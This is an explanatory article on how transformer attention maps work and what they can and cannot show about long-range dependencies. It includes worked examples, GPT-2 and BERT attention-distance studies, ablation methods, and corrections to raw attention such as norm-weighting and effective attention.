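# Attention maps and long-range dependencies in transformers

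## Long-range dependencies and what an attention map shows

An attention map is a table of numbers from a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Each number is the share of attention that one piece of the input gives to another. Researchers usually draw the table as a heatmap, with darker cells for larger shares. A dark cell that links two distant words looks like proof that the model has connected them.

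In a long-range dependency, the right prediction at one point depends on something far away. For example, the murderer's name on a novel's last page may depend on a remark in chapter two, and a function call late in a program depends on a definition near its top. Whether trained transformers use such dependencies is a separate question from whether attention maps can show it, and a heatmap alone is not enough to answer either.

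### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer reads its input as tokens. In text, a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark; in a protein model, it is one amino acid. Small details of spelling and spacing affect how text is split. For example, the name "Ralph" is often one token after a space but can split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

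The model keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token, usually called the residual stream. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. A standard layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own map. Mistral-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps for a single passage.

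In a causal model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. GPT-2 and Mistral-7B are causal because they are trained to predict the next token and must not have access to it in advance. In a bidirectional model, such as Google's BERT, tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. The 2017 Transformer, a translation system, combined a bidirectional encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that generated the translation with later tokens masked.

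There is no agreed distance at which a token counts as "far". Protein researchers use a low threshold. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) follows their convention, in which two amino acids 6 to 11 positions apart are short-range, 12 to 23 medium-range, and 24 or more long-range. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, counted tokens 65 or more places back as far when measuring Mistral-7B's attention in passages of 2,048 tokens. In the same paper's recall experiments, he counted only tokens beyond the latest 8,192 as far. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LongAttn*, also set the line at 8,192, a quarter of the length of their 32,768-token texts. Sixty-five tokens is two or three sentences and 8,192 is a long chapter, so a finding about attention at the shorter distance is weak evidence about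 the longer one.

### One row of a map, worked out

A head starts by computing three vectors for each token from its residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes that token's query and multiplies it with the key of every token it may attend to, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when query and key match well. The head divides each dot product by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a key. Then it applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights. Finally the head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the products together. In symbols:

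$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and $QK^{T}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax acts on each row separately. Vaswani and colleagues added the division by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products tend to grow with $d$, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the model gets almost no training signal.

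Take the three tokens "The", "dog" and "barks" in a causal model, with made-up vectors of four entries, so that $\sqrt{d} = 2$. Let the query of "barks" be (2, 0, 1, 0), and let the keys be (0, 1, 0, 1) for "The", (2, 0, 0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 0, 0, 0) for "barks". The dot products are 0, 4 and 2. Halved, they are 0, 2 and 1. Raising $e$ to those powers gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by that total gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. That is one row of the map. With invented scores for the other two rows as well, the whole map might be:

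| Attending token | The | dog | barks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| barks | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Shading each cell by its number turns the table into a heatmap. Each row is the token that attends, and each column is a token it attends to (some authors swap the axes, which you can check by seeing whether the rows or the columns sum to 1). The diagonal holds each token's attention to itself, and the further a cell is from the diagonal, the further apart its two tokens are. In a causal model, everything above the diagonal is blank. Strong attention from the end of a long passage to its beginning would appear as a dark cell in the bottom left corner.

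Each row must sum to 1, but a column can sum to more or less, and here the column for "The" sums to 1.82. Because the row total is fixed, a head must assign its full weight even when there is no useful information to fetch. That weight often goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a lot of attention and contributes almost nothing.

The map contains only the softmax part of the formula, not the values, which carry the content. Suppose the values in the example are (1, 0) for "The", (0, 2) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "barks". The head's output for "barks" is then about (0.33, 1.58), and most of it comes from "dog". If the value of "dog" were (0, 0), the map would be the same, but "dog" would contribute nothing. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that where a head reads from is separable from what it moves. Some researchers therefore reweight the raw maps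 to correct for distortions like this.

From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "dog" already contains information from other tokens, so a head that attends to that position receives a mixture. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) tested how this affects attention maps, using 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens. They used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an input would change an output, to work out what each BERT head's output depended on. The maps closely matched the contributions of the vectors entering each head, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90 percent of heads. They poorly matched the contributions of the original input words, which were spread much more evenly than the maps, especially after the fourth layer. A dark cell in a middle layer therefore links two positions, but it isn't enough to show a link between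 the two words printed on the axes.

### What the design permits

The attention formula contains no penalty for distance. In a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, information from the first of $n$ tokens has to pass through about $n$ steps to reach the last. In a layer with full attention it takes one step, however long the text. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for the transformer design, arguing that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn. They also noted that restricting attention to a neighbourhood of $r$ tokens lengthens the longest path to roughly $n/r$ steps.

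Full attention links any two tokens in one step, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length, so many current models use it in only a minority of their layers. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 32-layer model in which 27 layers attend only to a 128-token window and five attend to the whole text. The windowed layers can still relay information from token to token, but all 27 together reach back only about 3,400 tokens. Anything older has to come through one of the five global layers. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses ordinary softmax attention in 12 of its 48 layers. The other 36 compress the past into a running state of fixed size, with no separate entry for each earlier token.

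Even when a transformer's architecture allows it to link distant positions, it may not learn to do so. Training sets the matrices that produce queries and keys, and may never find a useful distant link. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that a transformer with standard training learned the first and last digits of a product but never the middle ones, which need information from many positions at once, although the architecture did not prevent it. Length alone can also make distant evidence harder to recall. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, point out that a longer context window gives each query more candidates to sort through, which can interfere with retrieval.

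### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of attention and distance tend to mix up claims about the text, the attention weights and the model's output. Each type of claim needs different evidence.

Whether a text contains long-range dependencies doesn't depend on any transformer. One test is whether more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used language models to measure how many bits it takes to encode the next character. For web text, the number kept falling out to about 10,000 characters of context, or some 2,000 tokens, while for poems it seemed to level off. They also counted pairs of characters directly, without a model, and found weak correlations between characters thousands of places apart. These correlations are weaker evidence of long-range dependencies,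 because distant characters could be correlated even if each character depended only on its neighbours. The falling bit count is better evidence, because if no dependency reached beyond some distance, text from beyond that distance would stop improving the prediction.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurement much further, to books and scientific documents of 131,008 tokens. Each doubling of the context improved prediction, though by roughly a fifth less than the doubling before, and they found no plateau. Because they used trained language models to measure this, the result also shows that those models make some use of distant text in aggregate. It does not identify which words helped or which attention heads retrieved them. One of the four models, Qwen3.5-9B, has full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers,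 so part of the benefit may have come through layers that have no ordinary attention map.

A raw attention map is direct evidence that a head puts weight on a distant token, because that claim is only about the weights. It is not direct evidence about the text or the model's output. Wu and colleagues score the long-range dependencies in a text by adding up the attention that falls at least 8,192 tokens back in the first layer of a Llama model. This may well be a useful shortcut for choosing training data, which was their aim, but they treat a fact about one layer of one model as a fact about the text.

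**The output changes when the distant token or the head changes.** This is a causal claim, and only an intervention can test it. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, show how far it can diverge from the claim about attention weights. Earlier work had identified four heads in GPT-2 small that reliably attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen gave the model 48 sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", where "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. They scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 means that it predicts as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 as if the window were. Then they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun.

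The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, but it should have dropped below 0.5 if those heads decided which noun the model treats as the subject. On this measure, the four heads did not have a reliably larger effect than four heads picked at random, though they did on a second measure that covers the whole next-word distribution. The nouns are only a few tokens from the verb, so the experiment is no evidence about long distances. It does show that a clean, interpretable pattern in a map can coexist with a modest effect on the output.

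### Ablation

The standard test of the causal claim is ablation, which means switching off part of the model, running it again on the same inputs and measuring what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the method, describes two common ways to ablate a head. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts.

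*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers rely on the average, zero ablation can do damage unrelated to the token the head was attending to. It can also put the model into internal states that never occur in normal use. Mean ablation is gentler, but in the paper's pilot tests it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The main results therefore use zero ablation, and the paper treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are removed completely.

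A narrower intervention blocks a single link between two tokens without disabling the rest of the head. In small transformers trained on bracket sequences, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that blocking one link to the correct earlier bracket destroyed nearly all accuracy on the long-distance cases. In these cases, the attention weight did correspond to an effect on the output.

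Small effects are harder to interpret than large ones. If two heads carry the same information, removing either one changes little, even though removing both changes a lot. Other parts of a model can also offset a missing head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists several examples of this self-repair, including backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when the main ones are removed, and argues that the offsetting parts already work against the head in the intact model. So a null result from removing one head is weak evidence that the model ignores the distant token. Changing or deleting the distant text avoids this problem because it takes the information away from every head at once, but it doesn't show which head or relay carried the information.

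## The 2017 Transformer figure and attention distance in GPT-2

"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) ends with a few pictures of attention, and people still use the first one to illustrate how a transformer handles a long-range dependency. It shows attention from the verb "making" in layer 5 of the 6-layer encoder, for a sentence containing the phrase "making the registration or voting process more difficult". Lines run from "making" to the words it attends to, with a different colour for each head. Many of the heads attend to "more" and "difficult". The figure is one row of each head's attention heatmap, drawn as lines instead of cells.

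### What one sentence can show

"Making" needs "more difficult" to complete it, and German has a single verb, *erschweren*, for the whole expression, so connecting these words should help a system translate into German. The figure shows that heads in a trained transformer can skip five intervening words and attend to the ones that complete the phrase.

The figure shows only one row from the maps of a single layer. The base model had six encoder layers with eight heads each, so it produced 48 encoder maps for a sentence. Vaswani and colleagues picked the example and didn't count how often such links occur. One sentence also can't show why the weight falls where it does. A head that always attended six or seven places ahead, whatever the words were, would produce the same lines. To rule that out, you would need to run the same heads on sentences where "more difficult" comes three words after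 "making", or twelve. To learn whether the translation depends on the heads, you would need to switch them off.

In the figure, "long-distance" means six or seven words. The model trained on separate sentence pairs, so training could not reward a link longer than a sentence. The verb "making" attends to words that come after it, which is possible only because the encoder is bidirectional. In GPT-2, a later token would have to attend back to "making" instead.

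Vaswani and colleagues called interpretability a "side benefit" of their design. Their caption for a second figure, about the pronoun "its", describes two heads as "apparently" involved in working out what the pronoun refers to, while the caption about "making" has no such hedge.

### Measuring distance over 10,000 sentences

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They sampled 100,000 sentences from 10,000 English Wikipedia articles, which were not in GPT-2's training set, and used 10,000 of the sentences for their measurements. The average sentence had 27.7 tokens.

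For each head they computed the attention distance, the average number of tokens that its attention spans:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the sentences, $i$ over the attending tokens and $j$ over the tokens that each may attend to, and $\alpha_{i,j}(x)$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$. The numerator sums each weight times the number of places it spans, and the denominator is the total weight. In the made-up map for "The dog barks" in the previous section, "dog" contributes 0.73 × 1 and "barks" contributes 0.09 × 2 + 0.67 × 1, for a total of 1.58. The three rows have a total weight of 3, so the attention distance is 0.53.

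Before applying the formula, Vig and Belinkov removed all attention to the first token of each sentence. That token received 57 percent of attention on average, and over 97 percent in some heads. They used the term "null attention" for attention that goes to a sink like this one.

Including or excluding the first token can change the result a lot. Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token, 500 places back, and 0.4 to the token just before it. The mean distance is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1, or about 300, although the head attends to nothing 300 places back. Without the first token, the formula divides 0.4 × 1 by 0.4 and gives 1. If the first token is a sink, 1 better describes what the head does. If the head uses information from the first token, 1 is wrong, and 300 at least shows that something far away matters.

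The effect would have been large even in Wikipedia sentences. In a sentence of average length, a typical token is about 13 places from the first one, so putting 57 percent of the attention weight on the first token would add roughly 7 tokens to the average distance. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would have an average distance of just under 7.

Removing the first token also has a drawback. If a head gives 97 percent of its attention to that token, its attention distance is then calculated entirely from the remaining 3 percent and doesn't reflect how small that share is.

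### Distance by layer and by head

Vig and Belinkov found the greatest attention distance in the deepest layers, and concluded that these layers capture longer-distance relationships. But the first two layers (0 and 1) have a larger distance than layers 2 to 4, probably because many of their heads spread their attention widely.

Attention distance varies greatly between heads, even within a layer, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens. Heads with more diffuse attention tend to have longer distances (a correlation of 0.61). A long distance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a head is tracking relationships, since a head can get a fairly long distance by averaging over all available tokens.

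Head 1 in layer 5 is the clearest exception. It has the longest distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, and one of the most concentrated patterns. That distance is about twice that of a head that spreads its attention evenly over an average sentence. The head attends to individual words in repeated phrases, which often occur far apart. A fixed preference for certain positions could not explain this pattern, because the distance varies with where the earlier phrase is. The 14.2 figure probably reflects mostly tokens where a phrase repeats, because when nothing repeats, much of the head's attention may go to the first token, which the formula leaves out.

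To test how well attention matches grammar, Vig and Belinkov also parsed the sentences and measured the share of each head's attention that connects two words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. The match was best in the middle layers, and they single out layers 2 to 4, which have the shortest attention distance. Across heads, the correlation between distance and grammatical match was −0.73.

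Much of that correlation arises because grammatically related tokens tend to be close together. Adjacent tokens have a 42 percent chance of being in a direct grammatical relation, tokens five places apart 7 percent, and tokens ten places apart 2 percent. A head that attends to nearby tokens can therefore score well without any sensitivity to grammar. Head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token almost regardless of what it is, has the best grammatical match of all 144 heads. Its score of 0.42 equals the rate for adjacent tokens.

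The long-range heads in the deepest layers seem to be more specialized. One head in layer 11 attends from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun. In the phrase "prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", it links "Germany" back to "prospects", about ten tokens earlier. Vig and Belinkov suggest that this helps to predict the next verb. This example is perhaps the closest GPT-2 counterpart to the "making" figure, and it has a similar weakness, because they found their examples by searching for the sentences that drew the strongest attention from each head.

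They did not ablate any heads, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia has a narrow style and that much longer texts need study. The sentences average 27.7 tokens, so hardly any link can be long-range by the 65-token threshold that Oskin used for Mistral-7B. The finding that deeper layers attend further is therefore about distances within a sentence.

### Does the measure hold up elsewhere?

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a quite different kind of attention. Each head looks for an earlier key that exactly matches its query and reads from that position alone, without a softmax average, so its attention distance is a count of tokens. In the largest model, with 834 million parameters and 576 heads, most heads read mostly from short distances in windows of 16,384 tokens, and the later layers had more long-range heads. A head can also find no match, and 56 never did,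 so this result shouldn't depend on how one treats attention sinks.

BERT looks different from GPT-2. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, measured which pairs of tokens receive similar output vectors from the same head, in inputs of 128 tokens. In the first layer, similar pairs occurred at almost any distance. In the middle layers they were very close together, and in the last layers only slightly further apart, often within one sentence. This doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result, because the study measured outputs rather than attention weights and BERT is bidirectional, but it does make claims about transformers in general look premature.

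Papers still differ in how they treat the first token. *Prism Transformer* (Aggarwal, 2026) compared ordinary models with models that have a few wide heads in the early layers and more, narrower heads later. The models had 124 to 757 million parameters and a context of 1,024 tokens. Aggarwal averaged attention distance only over tokens in the second half of the context, which improves on the 2019 method because tokens near the start have nothing distant to attend to. The modified models attended more locally than the ordinary ones in the early layers and further back in the middle layers.

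But the formula includes the first token, which is on average almost 770 places before the tokens Aggarwal measured. One extra percentage point of attention on it raises the average distance by 7 or 8 tokens. The increase in the middle layers could therefore mean that the heads gather information from further back, as Aggarwal believes, or that slightly more weight goes to a sink.

The best support for attention distance as a measure comes from an ablation in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Jeon and Ham, 2026). Jeon and Ham studied models that start from masked text and fill it in over several passes, attending in both directions. They built documents with masked words in the middle and placed the evidence needed to fill them in at varying distances on either side. Then they ranked the heads in each layer of LLaDA-8B by attention distance and zeroed the outputs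 of either the top or the bottom quarter.

Removing the far-attending heads reduced accuracy much more than removing the near-attending ones, and the gap grew as the evidence moved further away. So as a group, at least, heads with a long attention distance matter more for using distant text in this model. But attention distance was a poor guide to which layers mattered. When Jeon and Ham removed the far-attending heads from one layer at a time, the loss of accuracy varied substantially between layers.

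They also found that the ranking of heads hardly changed from one text to the next, with a mean rank correlation of 0.94 over 700 samples. Attention distance is thus largely a stable property of the head. That is useful for finding heads to study, but it also means that you may learn little about a text from a head's long attention distance on it.

### Position and content

A head can attend to a distant token because of what the token is or because of where it is. In GPT-2's first layer it is possible to separate the two fairly cleanly, since GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the vector for the token itself. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used this to split each first-layer head's attention into two parts. The positional part, which he calls a kernel, is the pattern the head would have if every token in the text were identical.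 The content part is a factor for each token that raises or lowers its share. For a fixed attending token, the weight on position $i$ is approximately

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{p_i\, c_i}{\sum_{j} p_j\, c_j}$$

where $p_i$ is the positional share and $c_i$ the content factor of the token at that position. Suppose that three tokens have positional shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their content factors are 1, 1 and 4. The products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, which add up to 1.6, so the weights are 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50. The third token wins because of its content, in spite of its position. If all three factors were 1, the weights would simply be the positional shares, and the map would look the same for any text.

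The split is an approximation, because GPT-2 rescales each token's vector before computing the keys, which mixes position and content. Gibson checked it against the true maps on 100 texts for the six heads he studied most closely. Typically only about 5 percent of the attention landed on different tokens.

He found three kinds of kernel in the first layer. Some heads focus on nearby tokens, some have a preference that decays slowly with distance, and some treat all positions about equally. The six heads are of the slowly decaying kind, and their attention depends only weakly on content. Together they produce roughly a weighted average of the surrounding text, which the feed-forward part of the layer can use to detect what sort of text it is. For example, one neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise its activation, and "favor",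 "defense" and "Texas" lower it. Over 1,000 texts, Gibson's approximation of what these heads contribute to such neurons had a median correlation of 0.95 with their actual contribution.

If one of these six heads gives some weight to "colour" 40 tokens back, that isn't evidence of a relation between "colour" and the attending word, because almost any word in that position would have received a similar weight. The earlier text still matters, since the model picks up from it that the writer is probably British, but it contributes as part of an average that no single cell shows. When a head has a flat kernel, though, its positional part favours no token over another, so a dark cell far from the diagonal must come from the content of the tokens.

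This result also casts doubt on using first-layer attention to measure the dependencies in a text, as Wu and colleagues do with a Llama model, although it may not apply directly to Llama. Llama and most other recent models use rotary position embedding instead of adding position vectors. This method rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Gibson points out that the same head could then favour one token over another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones, and a preliminary look at the Pythia models did not rule this out.

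Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, tested models of this kind without splitting the formula. They gave Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models lists of 256 pairs of names and favourite colours, followed by a question about one person. Then they swapped two blocks of the list and compared the attention before and after. A head is positional if its attention stays at the same places, and symbolic if its attention moves with the text. They proved that a head can be close to both only if its attention is nearly uniform.

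Symbolic heads mostly relied on the slowest rotations. This makes sense because a slow rotation barely changes the match between a query and a key as the distance grows, so a head can find the right content wherever it is. In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) report that many real models have positional heads in the early layers and symbolic ones deeper down. This may partly explain why attention distance grows with depth. Vig and Belinkov had already seen a version of this pattern in GPT-2, where attention in the first layers varied little from one sentence to another.

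### How the pattern develops in training

A preference for recent tokens is not built into GPT-2. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch and tracked how attention varied with position. They put the 500 most frequent tokens in the training data in random order, then repeated the sequence. For each token in the second copy, they recorded each attention head's scores for tokens in the first copy by lag, the number of places from the matching token. A lag of 0 is the same token, and a lag of +1 is the token that followed it. They averaged the scores over ten random orders, so word meaning should have little influence.

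Before training, the scores had no slope towards recent tokens. In GPT-2 small, trained on Wikipedia text, a slope developed and levelled off after about 3,000 of the 4,000 training steps. By then most heads favoured recent tokens, the earliest tokens, tokens near the match, or a combination of these. The models trained on larger samples of web text often had more complicated patterns, so a single slope describes them less well.

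Mistry and colleagues also varied the strength of the position vectors, multiplying them by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. In the heads they selected, the slope was zero with no position vectors and 0.0053 per token at double strength, compared with 0.0029 in the standard model. All five models still predicted text about equally well, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) of 19.7 or 19.8. So the tilt of attention towards nearby tokens can change a lot without much effect on prediction quality, and I wouldn't infer from a steeper tilt that a model makes less use of distant text.

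The heads they selected are mostly what researchers call induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it, so the model can continue a repeated sequence. Head 1 in layer 5 of the GPT-2 model that Vig and Belinkov studied fits that description. In the repeated sequence the target is 499 tokens back, so these heads can attend a long way, but the region they attend to is narrow. After the matching token, the extra attention typically falls to about a third every 2 to 4 tokens.

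To test whether the output depends on these heads, Mistry and colleagues gave the trained models 500 random tokens followed by a repeat of the middle one, about 250 places back. The models gave the token that had followed it the first time roughly ten times the probability they gave it early in training. Switching off the strongest induction heads, about 5 percent of all heads, eliminated this effect. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers weakened it much less, especially in the models trained on web text.

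## Separator tokens in BERT and three corrections to the raw map

Vig and Belinkov left GPT-2's first token out of their calculation. That works when a single, known token causes the problem. In BERT, several kinds of token attract attention that seems to have little effect, and around 2020 three groups proposed corrections that apply to every cell of the map.

### Where BERT's attention goes

BERT's input has a special classification token at the start and a special separator token after each passage of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia. Most were 128 tokens long and consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, so each contained two separators.

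In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the two separators, which would together get about 1/64 if heads spread their attention evenly. Heads in the early layers favoured the classification token, and those in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas.

Like GPT-2's first token, the separators can inflate a head's attention distance. If they stand in the middle and at the end of a 128-token input, the average token is 32 places from the first and 64 from the second. If it gives each a quarter of its attention, they add about 24 tokens to its attention distance. So BERT's raw maps can look strongly long-range for a reason unrelated to the text.

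Clark and colleagues found no evidence that separators collect summaries of their paragraphs for heads in later layers to read, which would make attention to separators useful. If they did, heads would attend broadly over the paragraph when updating a separator, but over 90 percent of the attention from separators went to the separators themselves.

"What Does BERT Look At?" suggests that attention to a separator is a "no-op", the default when a head's function doesn't apply. For example, head 10 in layer 8 attends from a verb's direct object to the verb. It picks the right word 87 percent of the time, against 40 percent for always choosing the word two places to the left. When the current word isn't a noun, the same head mostly attends to a separator.

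They also used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's predictions. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to separators were very small. This supports the no-op reading, although gradients only cover small changes and the paper didn't test switching the attention off.

When Clark and colleagues ignored the special tokens and looked at which word got the most attention, they found some longer links. Head 4 in layer 5 often linked a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of it. It was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for choosing the nearest other mention and 52 percent for choosing the nearest one with the same main word. These links are usually longer than grammatical ones, though the documents were cut to 128 tokens.

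### Multiplying each weight by the size of its vector

A head adds up vectors, and the attention weight is only one of the two things that determine how large each vector is. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's output matrix $W^O$ has mapped it back to the dimension of the residual stream. They propose plotting the norm of token $j$'s whole contribution, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$, instead of $\alpha_{i,j}$. This norm equals the weight times the norm of $f(x_j)$.

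Suppose that a head gives most of its attention to a separator, some to a nearby word and a little to a far one:

| Attended token | Raw weight | Length of its vector | Weight × length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separator | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Near word | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Far word | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |

The far word's cell is the lightest of the three in the raw map and the darkest in the corrected map, where it has about 60 percent of the total.

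I made up these lengths to be extreme.

In BERT-base, the lengths within a head typically vary by about 22 percent around their average, so the two maps differ only moderately for most ordinary words. But in the most variable head, the lengths ranged from about 1 to 12.7.

Kobayashi and colleagues reused 992 of the Wikipedia sequences and found that separators, classification tokens and punctuation contribute little despite their large weights. For separators, the weights and vector lengths partly cancel. The rank correlation between them was −0.69, so heads that attend more to a separator tend to get shorter vectors from it. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while raw weights were almost unrelated to frequency.

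They also tested the method against word alignments made by people. A translation model has heads that attend from the translation to the source sentence, and the darkest cell for each English word indicates the corresponding German word. The raw weights had an error rate of 29.8 percent in the best layer, and the corrected map 25.0 percent. Two dedicated alignment tools had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. The best layer also had the largest corrected values on average, so it could have been identified without the human alignments.

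The method's main weakness is that it measures the length of each vector but ignores its direction. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each gets a value of 3 in the corrected map, even though their contributions cancel. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. In addition, the method describes what a head receives from other positions, and by the middle layers the vectors at those positions already mix information from several tokens.

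### What the rest of the layer does

The head's output is added to a residual stream that already holds the token's own vector. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), the same group extended the calculation to include this vector, and then layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. They computed how much of a token's updated vector comes from other tokens and how much from the token itself. For BERT-base on the Wikipedia texts, the average share from other tokens depended heavily on what they counted:

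| What the calculation includes | Share from other tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual stream | 48.6% |
| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual stream | 22.3% |
| The same, plus layer normalization | 18.8% |

With all three corrections applied, the heatmaps become almost diagonal. In an average layer, all the other tokens, near and far, together contribute less than a fifth of a token's new vector. The share was lower in larger models, at 15 percent in BERT-large and 37 percent in BERT-tiny. A small share can still matter, since BERT mostly needs to keep the words it already has, and the contributions add up over 12 layers. But a dark cell in an ordinary heatmap can correspond to a small change in the vector.

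The feed-forward part was harder to include because it isn't linear, so its output for a sum of vectors is not the sum of its outputs for each vector. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a zero input to the actual one and so divides the output exactly among the inputs.

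The feed-forward part handles each token separately, but the vector it receives mixes information from different tokens, and it can amplify some of that information more than the rest. In BERT and GPT-2, the feed-forward part changed the maps noticeably, especially in certain layers. It tended to strengthen links between word pieces that form a word and between words that form a fixed expression, which are mostly links between neighbours. The surrounding residual stream and normalization then partly cancelled these changes.

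### Removing the part of the map that cannot matter

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for long enough texts, a head's output could have come from other attention weights.

Suppose a head's values are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give an output of 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The two maps look quite different, but later parts of the model receive the same output from the head in both cases.

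The difference between the two rows, (0.3, −0.6, 0.3), is in the null space of the values, the set of all rows that give zero when multiplied by the values. Adding any such row to the weights leaves the output unchanged. To compute *effective attention*, you split each row of the map into a part in the null space and a part at right angles to it, and discard the null-space part:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Projection}_{\text{null space}}(A)$$

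In the example, both rows reduce to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which still gives 2.

The size of the null space depends on the length of the text. In BERT-base a value has 64 entries, so at most 64 tokens can have linearly independent values. With up to 64 tokens there is usually no null space, and the effective map equals the raw one. With $n > 64$ tokens, the null space has at least $n - 64$ dimensions, which is 64 of 128 for a text of 128 tokens and 448 of 512 for a text of 512. More of the raw map can then be irrelevant to the output, and Brunner and colleagues found that the correlation between raw and effective maps falls as texts get longer. A head's output therefore determines its weights least in long texts, where long-range dependencies matter most.

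On the same kind of Wikipedia data, the peak in attention to separators in the middle layers vanished, as did the sharp peak for punctuation in layers 10 to 12. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) tested this more widely with BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks. They used a classifier to sort 1,000 attention maps by visual pattern. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of maps dominated by vertical stripes (many tokens attending to the same one) fell from 27.9 to 11.5 percent.

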